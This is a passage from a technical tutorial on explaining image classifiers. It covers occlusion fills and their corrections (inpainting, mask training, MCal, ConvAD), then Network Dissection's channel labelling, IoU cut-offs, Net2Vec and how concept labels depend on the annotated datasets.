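Here, n is the number of segments and s runs from 0 to n. A high score means the network still recognises what is left. The fill had the largest effect on the score, with a typical spread of 0.19, compared with 0.07 for the number of segments, 0.06 for the network and 0.04 for the shape of the segments.

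Diffusion fills scored highest. Pieces of other training photographs scored poorly because they contradict the rest of the picture, even though their pixels are natural. The results also depended on how the network had been trained. Segments filled with average colour disrupted one ResNet-50, while another ResNet-50, trained with a more elaborate procedure, recognised heavily covered images with confidence. People can't tell how a particular network will react to a covered image by looking at it.

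The score can mislead, because a fill that redraws the hidden object, or a segment whose outline reveals it, also keeps the probability high. Blücher and colleagues found that segments following object outlines raised the score for simple fills, which they attribute to information leaking through the outline. A high score is therefore a good sign only if the fill has removed the content.

They also propose a measure that makes the ranking less sensitive to the fill. They remove the segments in two orders, most influential first and least influential first, and average the probability over each. They then subtract the first average from the second, and the difference is large when the heatmap is faithful. With this measure, the 40 set-ups produced only seven rankings, which differed mainly in the order of the lower-ranked methods.

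### Blurring and inpainting

Blurring the region is almost as easy as painting it grey. Jain and colleagues found that blurring reduced missingness bias in the ResNet-50 but did not eliminate it. They could also still roughly make out the class of an image after blurring all of it. If the score stays the same after a blur, the region may be unimportant, or the network may still be able to use what is left of it.

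Inpainting fills the region with generated content that matches its surroundings. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) combines it with the preservation game from the previous section, using a generator to fill in everything outside the kept region. The program tries many random masks, generates a new fill for each, and gradually learns which pixels to keep. This takes about a minute per image on one graphics processor and requires a generator trained beforehand. Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) also fill removed regions with a generative model, according to *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026).

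Chang and colleagues used 1,971 ImageNet photographs to measure how much of each heatmap lay outside the box annotators had drawn around the object. The share was smallest for one of the generative fills. They treat highlighted pixels outside the box as artefacts, but the network might be using the background. Highlighting the spoon in the picture labelled "chocolate sauce", for example, would count as an error by this measure. A smaller share outside the box therefore makes the maps look more sensible but doesn't prove that they are more faithful.

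The generator can also put back what the user wanted to remove. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout. If a snout is the most likely content for the gap, the generator may draw another one, and the score then hardly changes even if the network depends heavily on snouts. This is the same problem as with the wheel that was worth only 0.5, and a better generator makes it more likely.

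### Training with masks, or correcting the output

Covering part of an image changes a network's predictions less if the network was trained on many covered images. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the patches blacked out. They could then remove many more patches before its predicted labels changed, and the deletion test could again distinguish LIME explanations of the network's predictions from random ones. Training took about 20 hours on four graphics processors.

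The objection to ROAR also applies here if the retrained network is used only to produce explanations. It does not apply if the network in actual use was trained this way from the start, as happens in some modern training procedures. But Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained this way still relied on the shape of the mask for classes such as sunglasses, even though training had made it robust to grey areas.

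Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper correction, MCal, which leaves the network as it is and adjusts only its logits:

corrected logits = W × logits + b

They fit W and b on pairs of complete and partly covered images, so that the corrected label for the covered image matches the network's label for the complete one. They measure the bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the network predicts each class for covered images and how often it does for complete ones. Suppose it labels half of a set of complete brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 20% of the covered scans "tumour" and 80% "healthy". The bias is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. It would be zero if the proportions were the same.

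Across medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced this bias more than retraining did, though retraining worked better for brain scans. The image tests used a vision transformer, so it is uncertain how well MCal works for convolutional networks. MCal also has m² + m parameters for m classes, which is 6 for two classes but 1,001,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Sridhar and colleagues warn that a correction with so many parameters can overfit.

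A more basic problem is that the correction targets the original label even when the patch hides the tumour. It uses only the logits, so it can't distinguish a drop in score caused by the black patch itself from one caused by the loss of evidence. Equal class proportions don't rule out this error, since mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out.

### Switching off the affected parts of the network

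Another approach is to keep the covered region out of the calculation altogether. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) do this in *Activation-Deactivation* with a mechanism called ConvAD, which they add to a trained convolutional network without further training. It receives the original photograph and a mask that has a 1 for each visible pixel and a 0 for each covered one. It then works as follows:

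1. Run the first convolutional layer as usual.
2. For each position in its output, calculate what fraction of the filter's window was visible.
3. Make a new mask, with a 1 where this fraction is above a threshold τ and a 0 elsewhere.
4. Before the next convolution, multiply every activation map by the new mask, which sets the values at covered positions to zero.
5. Repeat this for each layer. Where an operation such as pooling changes the size of the maps, apply a mask both before and after it.

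If six of the nine pixels in a 3-by-3 window are visible, the visible fraction is 0.67, so the position stays on with τ = 0 and goes off with τ = 0.7. Turning a position off sets all channels to zero there, whereas channel ablation sets one channel to zero at all positions. Chanchal and colleagues prove that the output is unchanged when nothing is covered.

Researchers tested ConvAD on three networks and four image collections, using 150 images from each collection. An existing tool searched for a small set of pixels sufficient for the network to keep its label, using either ConvAD or one of four constant fills. The researchers then pasted these pixels onto 100 plain backgrounds and counted how often the network gave the original label. ConvAD's pixel sets were usually the most robust, with an improvement of up to 62.5%, although results for one collection were mixed when the confidence threshold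 was low. None of the four constant fills was consistently the best. When the pixels were pasted onto photographs of other classes, the success rate was much lower, at about 20% for ConvAD's sets at the strictest confidence setting.

ConvAD's sets were also larger in most cases, by up to 19.5%. A larger piece of an object is easier to recognise on any background, so size may account for some of the improvement. In one example, ConvAD's set contained the head and horns of an ibex, while the sets found with constant fills contained small areas of background. ConvAD's explanation is more intuitive, but the test doesn't show which better describes how the network classified the original photograph.

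ConvAD also has difficulties at the border of the covered region, where it cannot separate the visible and covered values within a window. A higher threshold τ switches off more of these positions but also discards visible evidence. Chanchal and colleagues used τ = 0 throughout. At that setting, a 3-by-3 filter that moves one pixel at a time narrows the switched-off area by two pixels per layer, so a patch 8 pixels wide would no longer switch off any positions after four such layers. Small, scattered patches are harder still to handle, because one window may overlap several of them.

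The zeros may also create artefacts. Balasubramanian and Feizi had developed a similar method, layer masking, in 2022, and found that zeros next to visible values produced strong false responses along the border. They therefore fill the edge of the gap with averages of the neighbouring values before every layer. With half of the image removed in random patches, a ResNet-50 using layer masking kept an accuracy of more than 70%. Chanchal and colleagues compared ConvAD only with constant fills, so it isn't known which of the two methods works better. Unlike plain occlusion, both require access to the inside of the network.

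### The case for plain occlusion

An occlusion heatmap correctly records how the network responds to a grey square at each position. It is a mistake, though, to attribute every drop in the score to the content the square hides. The remedies make that attribution safer, but each changes what is being examined. Retraining produces a different network, MCal alters the output, ConvAD alters the calculation, and inpainting adds a second model with its own errors.

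Methods that cover regions also do well in comparisons. Blücher and colleagues divided each image into 25 segments and used their measure that combines both removal orders, on which a random explanation scores zero. Removing one segment at a time, with a simple fill based on the surrounding pixels, scored 0.33. The best method that didn't cover anything, which traces the network's output back through the layers, did about as well at 0.35, while plain gradients scored 0.25. Shapley values scored 0.47 with the same fill. The test also used that fill, which gave these methods an advantage, but Shapley values with a plain average colour still scored 0.40.

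Users can also check whether the fill is responsible for a result by trying several. If the wheel stands out whether the patch is grey, black, blurred or inpainted, its importance is unlikely to come from the colour of any one fill. Testing four fills at the 625 patch positions from the previous section takes 2,500 runs of the network, plus one for the uncovered photograph. It also helps to record which class gains when the score for "car" falls. A rise in "crossword puzzle" suggests that the patch caused the fall, whereas "truck" more plausibly rises because the wheel is missing.

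Heatmaps made with different fills can agree and still contain an artefact, because the patches all have the same outline and a network that responds to square shapes may respond to each of them. Moving the patch slightly or changing its shape can reveal this. If the heatmaps differ between fills, the result depends on the fill, but the comparison doesn't show which heatmap is right.

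## How channels are matched to an annotated concept dataset

Occlusion heatmaps show where in an image the evidence for a class is, but not what that evidence consists of. Labelling the channels can help to identify it. Network Dissection, a labelling method that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats each channel as a crude segmentation model and scores how well it outlines each annotated concept.

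### The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues merged five collections of annotated images into one of roughly 60,000 images. They called it Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". Its concepts fall into six categories:

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE |
| Object | 584 | 491 | ADE, Pascal-Context |
| Part | 234 | 854 | ADE, Pascal-Part |
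| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | assigned by a program |

Most annotations label individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored positional words such as "left" and "top", and left out 29 words they considered too general, such as "machine" for a car. They kept only concepts with at least ten images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

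The dataset's stated total is 1,197 concepts, and each channel is tested separately on how well it outlines each one. The counts by category add up to 1,376, perhaps because some words belong to more than one category.

### From an activation map to a label

Network Dissection needs no training and no access to the network's gradients. For each channel, a program works through these steps:

1. Run all the Broden images through the network and store the channel's activation maps.
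2. Find the threshold T that only 0.5% of the values in all these maps exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations by bilinear interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. The marked pixels are the channel's mask.
5. For each concept, calculate the intersection over union (IoU) of the masks and the annotated regions.
6. Choose the concept with the highest IoU, and accept it as the channel's label if the score is above 0.04.

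The formula for step 5 is

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

where M is the mask for one image and L is the region annotated with the concept. The sums run over all images that have at least one label in the same category as the concept. Without this restriction, a channel could lose points for finding a wheel in a photograph on which annotators had marked only materials.

Imagine a tiny dataset of 22 images with 10,000 pixels each, all annotated with objects and parts. The mask of any channel then covers about 0.5% of 220,000 pixels, or 1,100 pixels. Suppose that one channel's mask and all the wheels in the dataset lie in these four images:

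| Image | Mask | Wheel | Overlap | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | 600 | 800 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Bicycle | 300 | 1,200 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Bus | 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Wall clock | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 1,100 | 2,400 | 700 | 2,800 |

The IoU for "wheel" is 700/2,800 = 0.25. The only car in the dataset covers 5,000 pixels, 550 of them in the mask, so the IoU for "car" is 550/(1,100 + 5,000 − 550) = 0.10. Both scores are above 0.04, and the channel gets the label "wheel" because "wheel" has the higher score. The label doesn't show that the channel missed the wheels of the bus and responded to a clock.

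The threshold is the same for all images, so a channel's mask can be large in one image and empty in the next. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) keep only the top 0.5% of activations because they found fewer object detectors with a stricter threshold, while more channels matched general concepts such as colours and textures with a looser one. For example, a channel that responded most strongly to paintings and another that responded most strongly to horses both matched "brown" best when the threshold was loose.

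IoU falls when a channel responds outside the concept and when it misses part of the concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows why both matter with a set of six animal pictures, three of them of pets, and a channel that responds only to the pets. Every picture that activates the channel shows an animal, so a score based only on those pictures rates "animal" as highly as "pet". IoU is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

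Oikarinen and colleagues also tested 18 scoring methods by either deleting half of a correct concept's labels at random or adding an equal number of false ones. A good method should give the altered labels a lower score, and IoU was one of only five that did so reliably in both tests. On parts of networks whose function was already known, IoU was worse than correlation at separating correct from incorrect descriptions, scoring 0.81 against 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Correlation uses the full range of activations, whereas IoU reduces them to "on" and "off", which the researchers suspect loses useful information. They add that it is hard to find one threshold that suits every channel.

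### How low is a score of 0.04?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) calls the cut-off "surprisingly low", objects that Bau and colleagues do not justify it, and points out that even their best examples have an IoU of only about 0.3. The project page of Bau and colleagues shows selected channels for houses, dogs, trains, plants and aeroplanes in three networks, with scores from 0.058 to 0.293.

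An IoU of 0.04 sounds like a match of 4%, but few concepts can come anywhere near a score of 1, because the mask is so small. Let m be the share of pixels in the mask and c the share that the concept covers. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two, so

highest possible IoU = min(m, c) / max(m, c)

If the mask has nothing to do with the concept, the expected overlap is m × c, and

IoU by chance = mc / (m + c − mc)

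For a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels, this gives:

| Concept's share of pixels | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept for an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.003 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.004 | 19% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.005 | impossible |

If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, even a channel whose mask lies entirely on the concept scores only 0.10. For the same concept, a score of 0.04 is almost nine times the score expected by chance.

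This calculation assumes that the channel is as active in the scored images as it is on average. The 0.5% is an average over all of Broden, but the IoU uses only images with a label in the concept's category. A channel that responds to trains may be more active in images with annotated objects than in close-ups of textures. If its mask covered 2% of the pixels in the scored images, the highest possible IoU for a concept covering 5% would be 0.40 instead of 0.10. The highest possible IoU therefore differs between channels, and some of the low scores may be further below it than the table indicates.

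Freiesleben's criticism still applies. At the cut-off, more than half of the mask can lie outside a concept that covers 5% of the pixels, and up to 92% can lie outside one that covers 0.5%. The same cut-off is therefore lenient for small concepts and impossible to meet for very large ones. The program also picks the best match from more than a thousand concepts, which makes a lucky match more likely than the chance column indicates, especially for concepts with only a few images.

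Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of labelled channels but not the ranking of networks. Their comparisons between networks are therefore more reliable than the label of any one channel that scores just above 0.04. For a single channel, it is better to report the score along with the label.

A channel with a low IoU can still be good at detecting its concept. In a later version of the method, described in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) kept the top 1% of activations and replaced the human annotations with the output of a segmentation model that recognises 1,825 concepts. The IoU cut-off remained at 0.04. In a VGG-16 trained to recognise types of scene, one channel matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. The channel's highest activation in each image distinguished the two aeroplane classes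 in ImageNet from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

The channel carries information about aeroplanes, but a strong response may not usually indicate one. If the channel correctly classified 85.6% of aeroplane images and 85.6% of all other images, and each of the 1,000 classes had the same number of images, false alarms would outnumber correct detections by about 84 to 1.

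### Would any mixture of channels do as well?

Network Dissection labels channels one at a time, which makes sense only if individual channels are more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had argued that they are not. They chose the images with the highest value of

⟨φ(x), v⟩

where φ(x) is the list of activations that an image x produces in a layer, and v is a list of weights. If v has a 1 for one unit and 0 for all others, these are simply the unit's top-activating images. Szegedy and colleagues also tried random weights, which mix all the units. In a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, the images selected by random mixtures seemed to have as much in common as those selected by single units. They concluded that the information lies in the layer as a whole and not in its individual units.

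Bau and colleagues tested this claim by rotating the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. A rotation replaces each channel with a weighted mixture of all of them, in such a way that another set of mixtures restores the originals exactly. Take a layer with only two channels, A for wheels and B for grass, each with a value of 10 for its own concept and 0 for the other. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

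C = (A + B)/√2 and D = (A − B)/√2

C has a value of 7.1 for both wheels and grass, so it no longer distinguishes them. D has a value of 7.1 for wheels and −7.1 for grass, so it still detects wheels. The layer now has one detector instead of two, but no information is lost, because (C + D)/√2 equals A.

Randomly rotating the 256 channels reduced the number of unique detectors (different concepts that matched at least one channel) by 80%. With partial rotations, the number fell gradually. The rotated layer can support exactly the same classifications as the original if the next layer reverses the rotation. To check whether a network could learn to use the rotated channels, Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers of an AlexNet. Its accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one. They repeated the rotation ten times each on networks trained on ImageNet and on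 Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and the number of detectors fell in both.

Szegedy and colleagues judged a few top-activating images by eye, whereas Bau and colleagues measured overlap across a whole dataset. These methods can give different results. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a mixture of channels seems to detect heads and its top images look highly consistent, but its IoU is lower than that of the best single channel for heads. A mixture may therefore pick out heads convincingly in its top images but respond to them less reliably in others.

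The rotation experiment is good evidence that single channels match Broden's concepts better than random mixtures of channels do, but it doesn't show that they match better than carefully chosen mixtures.

### Layers, training data and batch normalisation

The method needs no human judgement once the annotations exist, so Bau and colleagues could compare many layers and networks. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and the last layer had more channels for objects and parts. In the 2020 study, the end of VGG-16 showed a similar pattern. Its last convolutional layer had channels for 51 kinds of object and 22 parts, compared with 28 and 25 two layers earlier.

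Networks trained to recognise scenes had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet's objects, although nobody had labelled the objects in the scene photographs. Bau and colleagues suggest that detecting objects helps a network recognise scenes because a scene consists of several objects. An aeroplane, for instance, helps to identify an airfield or a hangar.

The training task also affects which concepts appear. Networks trained on tasks without human labels, such as solving image puzzles, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, which is unsurprising because its input had no colour.

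ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues caution that this measure may favour large networks, and when they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of channels, VGG came first. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels, with some changes to the layers after it, they found many more detectors at about the same accuracy. Widening it further, to 1,024 and 2,048 channels, added few new concepts.

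Batch normalisation is a training technique that rescales the activations in each layer to a similar average and spread. When the researchers added it to AlexNet, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell considerably. They suggest, but did not test directly, that rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the channels, with much the same effect as their deliberate rotation. ResNets also use batch normalisation and still had the most detectors, so the technique doesn't prevent channels from matching concepts.

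Labels can also change when training continues on a new task. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes. Of the 256 channels in its last convolutional layer, 139 kept the same concept. One of the others changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. A channel's label therefore applies only to the trained network that was analyzed, and anyone who retrains the network has to repeat the analysis.

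### Net2Vec: several channels for one concept

Network Dissection finds the concept that best matches each channel. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, instead look for the combination of channels that best matches a given concept. They point out that a network may need to represent far more concepts than a layer has channels, so it would have to use some channels for several concepts.

For each concept, they learn one weight per channel. At every position in the image, they calculate

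M = σ(Σ wₖ × [Aₖ > Tₖ])

The term in square brackets is 1 if the activation of channel k exceeds its top-0.5% threshold, and 0 otherwise. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the position counts as part of the concept if the result is above 0.5.

Suppose the weights for "wheel" are 2 for a channel that responds to tyres, 1.5 for one that responds to spokes and −3 for one that responds to clock faces. Where the first two channels are active, the sum is 3.5 and M is 0.97, so the position counts as a wheel. Where the tyre channel and the clock channel are both active, the sum is −1 and M is 0.27, so it doesn't. Without the negative weight, the tyre channel's activation would cause this second position to be wrongly counted as a wheel.

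Fong and Vedaldi learned such weights for the 682 Broden concepts with pixel annotations, and tested them on separate images. They compared each combination with the best single channel, mainly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The combination did at least as well for 91.6% of the concepts in the first convolutional layer and 75.7% in the last. Combinations scored up to four times as high as single channels, even for simple concepts such as colours.

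Net2Vec's IoU scores are not comparable with those of Network Dissection, because they count only images that contain the concept. A channel's score for wheels does not drop if the channel also responds to clocks in images without wheels. A high Net2Vec score therefore means that a channel or combination of channels outlines the concept well in images that contain it, but the same channel or combination may also respond to images that don't.

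How many channels a concept needs depends on the concept and the task. Combinations of the last layer's 256 channels outlined regions best, on average, with 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Fong and Vedaldi also trained combinations to detect only whether a concept was present somewhere in the image. Performance levelled off by about 50 channels for most categories, and by about 15 for scenes.

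Combinations did worse than single channels mainly for concepts with few training images or very small regions. With only a few dozen examples, the learned weights can fit accidental features of the training images. Small objects are hard to outline because AlexNet's last activation maps have only 13 by 13 values. These failures are more likely due to the difficulty of fitting the weights than to the network storing such concepts in single channels.

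Some channels match several concepts well. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'*, list 13 channels in the last layer with an IoU above 0.15 for more than one concept. One of them scored 0.21 for horses, 0.21 for sheep and 0.20 for cows, and seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals. Another matched bicycles, steering wheels, labyrinths and swirly textures, apparently because it responds to circular patterns. Network Dissection would give each of these channels only its highest-scoring label, but "sheep" would be too narrow for the first and "labyrinth" would be misleading for the second.

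The best single channel for a concept may respond more strongly to something else. For the channel that outlined trains best, the first picture of a train ranked only 27th among its top-activating images. For many pictures that contained a concept, that concept's best channel had an IoU of zero, often because none of its activations passed the threshold.

Labels for single channels are still informative. In the last layer, a channel's own IoU for a concept correlated significantly with its weight in the combination for 82% of the concepts, once negative weights were set to zero. A channel labelled "wheel" is therefore likely to be one of the more important channels for outlining wheels, but other channels may also contribute, and the channel may respond to other things as well.

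The weights for a concept also describe it in terms of the network's channels. Fong and Vedaldi compared these descriptions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two concepts have the same weights up to scale. The closest concept to "wheel" was "bicycle" (0.86) with the weights for outlining regions, and "headlight" (0.66) with the weights for detecting presence. Headlights don't look much like wheels, but they often occur in the same pictures, and weights for detecting presence can reflect that.

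This is also a reason to be cautious about Net2Vec. If a combination of channels detects wheels, the layer contains enough information to find wheels or things that accompany them. But the researchers chose the weights, so the network may never combine its channels in that way. Testing whether a channel or combination affects the class score requires intervening in the network.

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, examined how useful the labels are for explaining decisions. They grouped the channels of a VGG-16 by their Network Dissection labels, made a heatmap for each group, and ran a deletion test on all the heatmaps together. The lower the result, the better the groups separate the different pieces of evidence for a class. They compared these groups with random mixtures of channels and with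 mixtures learned from the network's own decisions:

| Heatmap method | Labelled channels | Random mixtures | Learned mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the output back through the layers | 3.03 | 3.47 | 2.53 |
| Shapley values | 3.03 | 2.78 | 2.45 |

The labelled groups did better than random mixtures with one heatmap method and worse with the other, while the learned mixtures did best with both. This doesn't contradict the rotation experiment. That experiment measured how well channels match Broden's concepts, and the channels that match best are not necessarily the best units for dividing up the evidence behind a decision.

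## What a fixed list of concepts leaves out

Network Dissection chooses each label from a predefined list of concepts. If nothing on the list fits a channel, the channel's best score may stay below the cut-off of 0.04, making the channel look uninterpretable. But if a related concept scores high enough, the channel gets that concept's name. The label can be wrong even when the list contains the right concept, because the score also depends on which images the annotators worked on.

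### A shop labelled "trade name"

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, describe a channel in a scene-recognition network that appears to respond to shops or shop windows. ADE20K, one of the collections that make up Broden, has no label for either. The best match they found in it was "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093, presumably because shop signs show names. When they added the missing concepts to the list, the new label included them and scored higher.

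Someone who saw only the first label would expect the channel to respond to lettering. The score gave no sign of a problem, since 0.093 would comfortably count as a match in Network Dissection. La Rosa and Gilpin noticed the problem by looking at the images that activated the channel.

### Different images, different labels

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of annotated images matters. They took a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and ran Network Dissection on it twice, once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal, another part of Broden. Of the 123 channels they labelled both times, 60 received very different concepts. These are five of their examples:

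| Channel | Label with ADE20K | IoU | Label with Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |
| 384 | washer | 0.043 | bicycle | 0.201 |

The labels for the first two channels are related, but those for the other three are not. A polysemantic channel could respond to both pool tables and horses, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a label from one collection usually scored below 0.04 in the other. They suspect that the labels differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images (about 1,200) but only 0.5% of the ADE20K images (about 100). Channel 384 may respond to round shapes, in which case its label depends on which round objects the images contain.

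Explanations of whole classes also changed with the choice of dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict the network's output from the concepts present in an image. For the class "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. They also tried TCAV, which represents each concept as a direction in a layer's activations. For the same concept, the directions from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were almost unrelated.

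Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using annotated images that resemble the network's training images. When La Rosa and Gilpin used ADE20K, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, to label the channels of a ResNet-50 trained only on photographs of birds, the best matches included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. These scores are high by Network Dissection's standards, and the channels did respond to pool tables and cars. But the bird photographs contain neither, so the labels don't help to explain how the network tells one bird from another.

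### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining the label "bathroom" by the presence of a toilet assumes the network can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this assumption by training a linear model to detect each Broden concept from the features of a ResNet-18. They measured success by normalised average precision, which is high when images containing the concept score highest and adjusts for how common the concept is.

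The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes of Places365. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the concepts, such as features of the plumage, and 65.9% for the species. IBD is a method that splits a prediction into contributions from concepts. In its explanations of ten scene classes, every class had at least one concept among its five most important that was harder to learn than the class. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

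The comparison favours the classes, because the scene network was trained end to end to recognise them, whereas the concepts were detected only by a linear model on top of features learned for another task. Using features from a network trained on Places365 made no significant difference, but the concept detectors were still linear. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the network has no information about bathtubs.

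This does make it less likely that the network first finds the bathtub and then concludes that the room is a bathroom. The concept may have a large weight only because bathtubs and bathrooms occur together. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, and add that this is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

### How many concepts people can use

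Ramaswamy and colleagues also studied how people cope with explanations made of many concepts. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, in which every concept had a weight for each of four scene classes. For each of ten images, participants ticked the concepts they could see, and a program added up the weights. Participants then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

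| Explanation | Median time per image | Share of present concepts recognised | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, "correct class" means that the concepts a participant ticked gave the highest total to the class the network had predicted. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers used only images for which ticking the concepts perfectly would lead to the right class, so all the errors in the first three rows came from concepts that participants missed or ticked wrongly. Concepts were hardly more useful than example images, and participants took longer with them.

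In a second task, participants saw how many of the network's predictions could be explained correctly with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and chose the explanation they preferred. Explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts received 82% of the votes in total, and those with 64 received 6%. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation should have no more than 32 concepts.

Ramaswamy and colleagues contrast this limit with the 1,197 concepts that Network Dissection uses, but the two numbers measure different things. Participants in their study had to check every concept in the explanation, whereas a Network Dissection user sees one label per channel, however long the list of concepts is. The limit becomes relevant when that user tries to explain a decision by reading the labels of all 256 channels in a layer. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect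 that developers looking for a fault might accept more complexity.

### The cost of outlining concepts

Each new concept added to the list requires someone to check the whole image collection, because an IoU score needs the concept's outline in every image where it appears. If an annotator overlooks a shop, for example, a channel's correct response to it looks like an error. At ten seconds per image, checking the 19,733 images from ADE20K once would take about 55 hours, not including the outlining.

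La Rosa and Gilpin call annotating concepts by hand costly and prone to inconsistencies. Annotators have to decide where a hill becomes a mountain, or whether a cushion is also a pillow, and their decisions may differ between collections. Some recent methods still depend on manual annotation. To trace how simple concepts turn into complex ones from layer to layer, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptFlow*, had to annotate two collections themselves, with 21 concepts for handwritten digits and 49 for ten kinds of animal. The networks they studied had only three and five convolutional layers.

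### Joining concepts with "and", "or" and "not"

Mu and Andreas proposed a way to get more out of existing annotations in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020). According to La Rosa and Gilpin, who build on it, a label can be a logical formula such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". The program makes a mask for each formula by combining the annotated masks pixel by pixel, and then calculates the IoU as before. Trying every formula would take too long, so it uses a beam search:

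1. Score every single concept and keep the best few, for instance five.
2. Extend each of these with every other concept, using AND, OR and AND NOT.
3. Score the new formulas and again keep the best five.
4. Stop at a maximum length, often three concepts, and return the formula with the highest IoU.

In the tiny dataset from the previous section, a channel's mask covered 1,100 pixels, 700 of them on wheels. The wheels covered 2,400 pixels, so the IoU was 0.25. Another 200 pixels of the mask lay on a wall clock. Suppose that annotators had also outlined the clock, which covered 300 pixels, including those 200. For "wheel OR clock", the overlap is 900 pixels and the union is 1,100 + 2,700 − 900 = 2,900, so the IoU rises to 0.31. The mask covered none of the bus's wheels, which took up 400 pixels. Excluding them with "(wheel OR clock) AND NOT bus" reduces the union to 2,500 and raises the IoU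 to 0.36.

The first extension is an improvement because it records that the channel responds to two kinds of round object. The second is doubtful, since the dataset has only one bus, and the channel may have missed its wheels because they were dark or partly hidden. A longer formula can always fit such accidents. Broden's 1,197 concepts give almost 2.9 million two-concept formulas, and the best of so many is likely to fit the images partly by luck. Allowing longer formulas also never lowers the best score, because the program can keep the shorter formula if no extension helps. A higher IoU is therefore weak evidence for a longer label unless it also holds on new images.

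The formulas still use the same list of concepts, and their maximum length may exclude a weaker concept that the channel also responds to.

### Class labels as tags

A classifier's training images already have class labels, which Oramas and colleagues used to select relevant channels without further annotation. In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters*, Nguyen, Hagenmayer and colleagues (2021) use these labels to name the channels. Their method, FilTag, runs the images of a class through the network, scales the activations in each layer to between 0 and 1, and averages them for each channel. The channels with the highest averages in a layer receive the class name as a tag. The user decides whether to tag a fixed number or a fixed share of channels per class.

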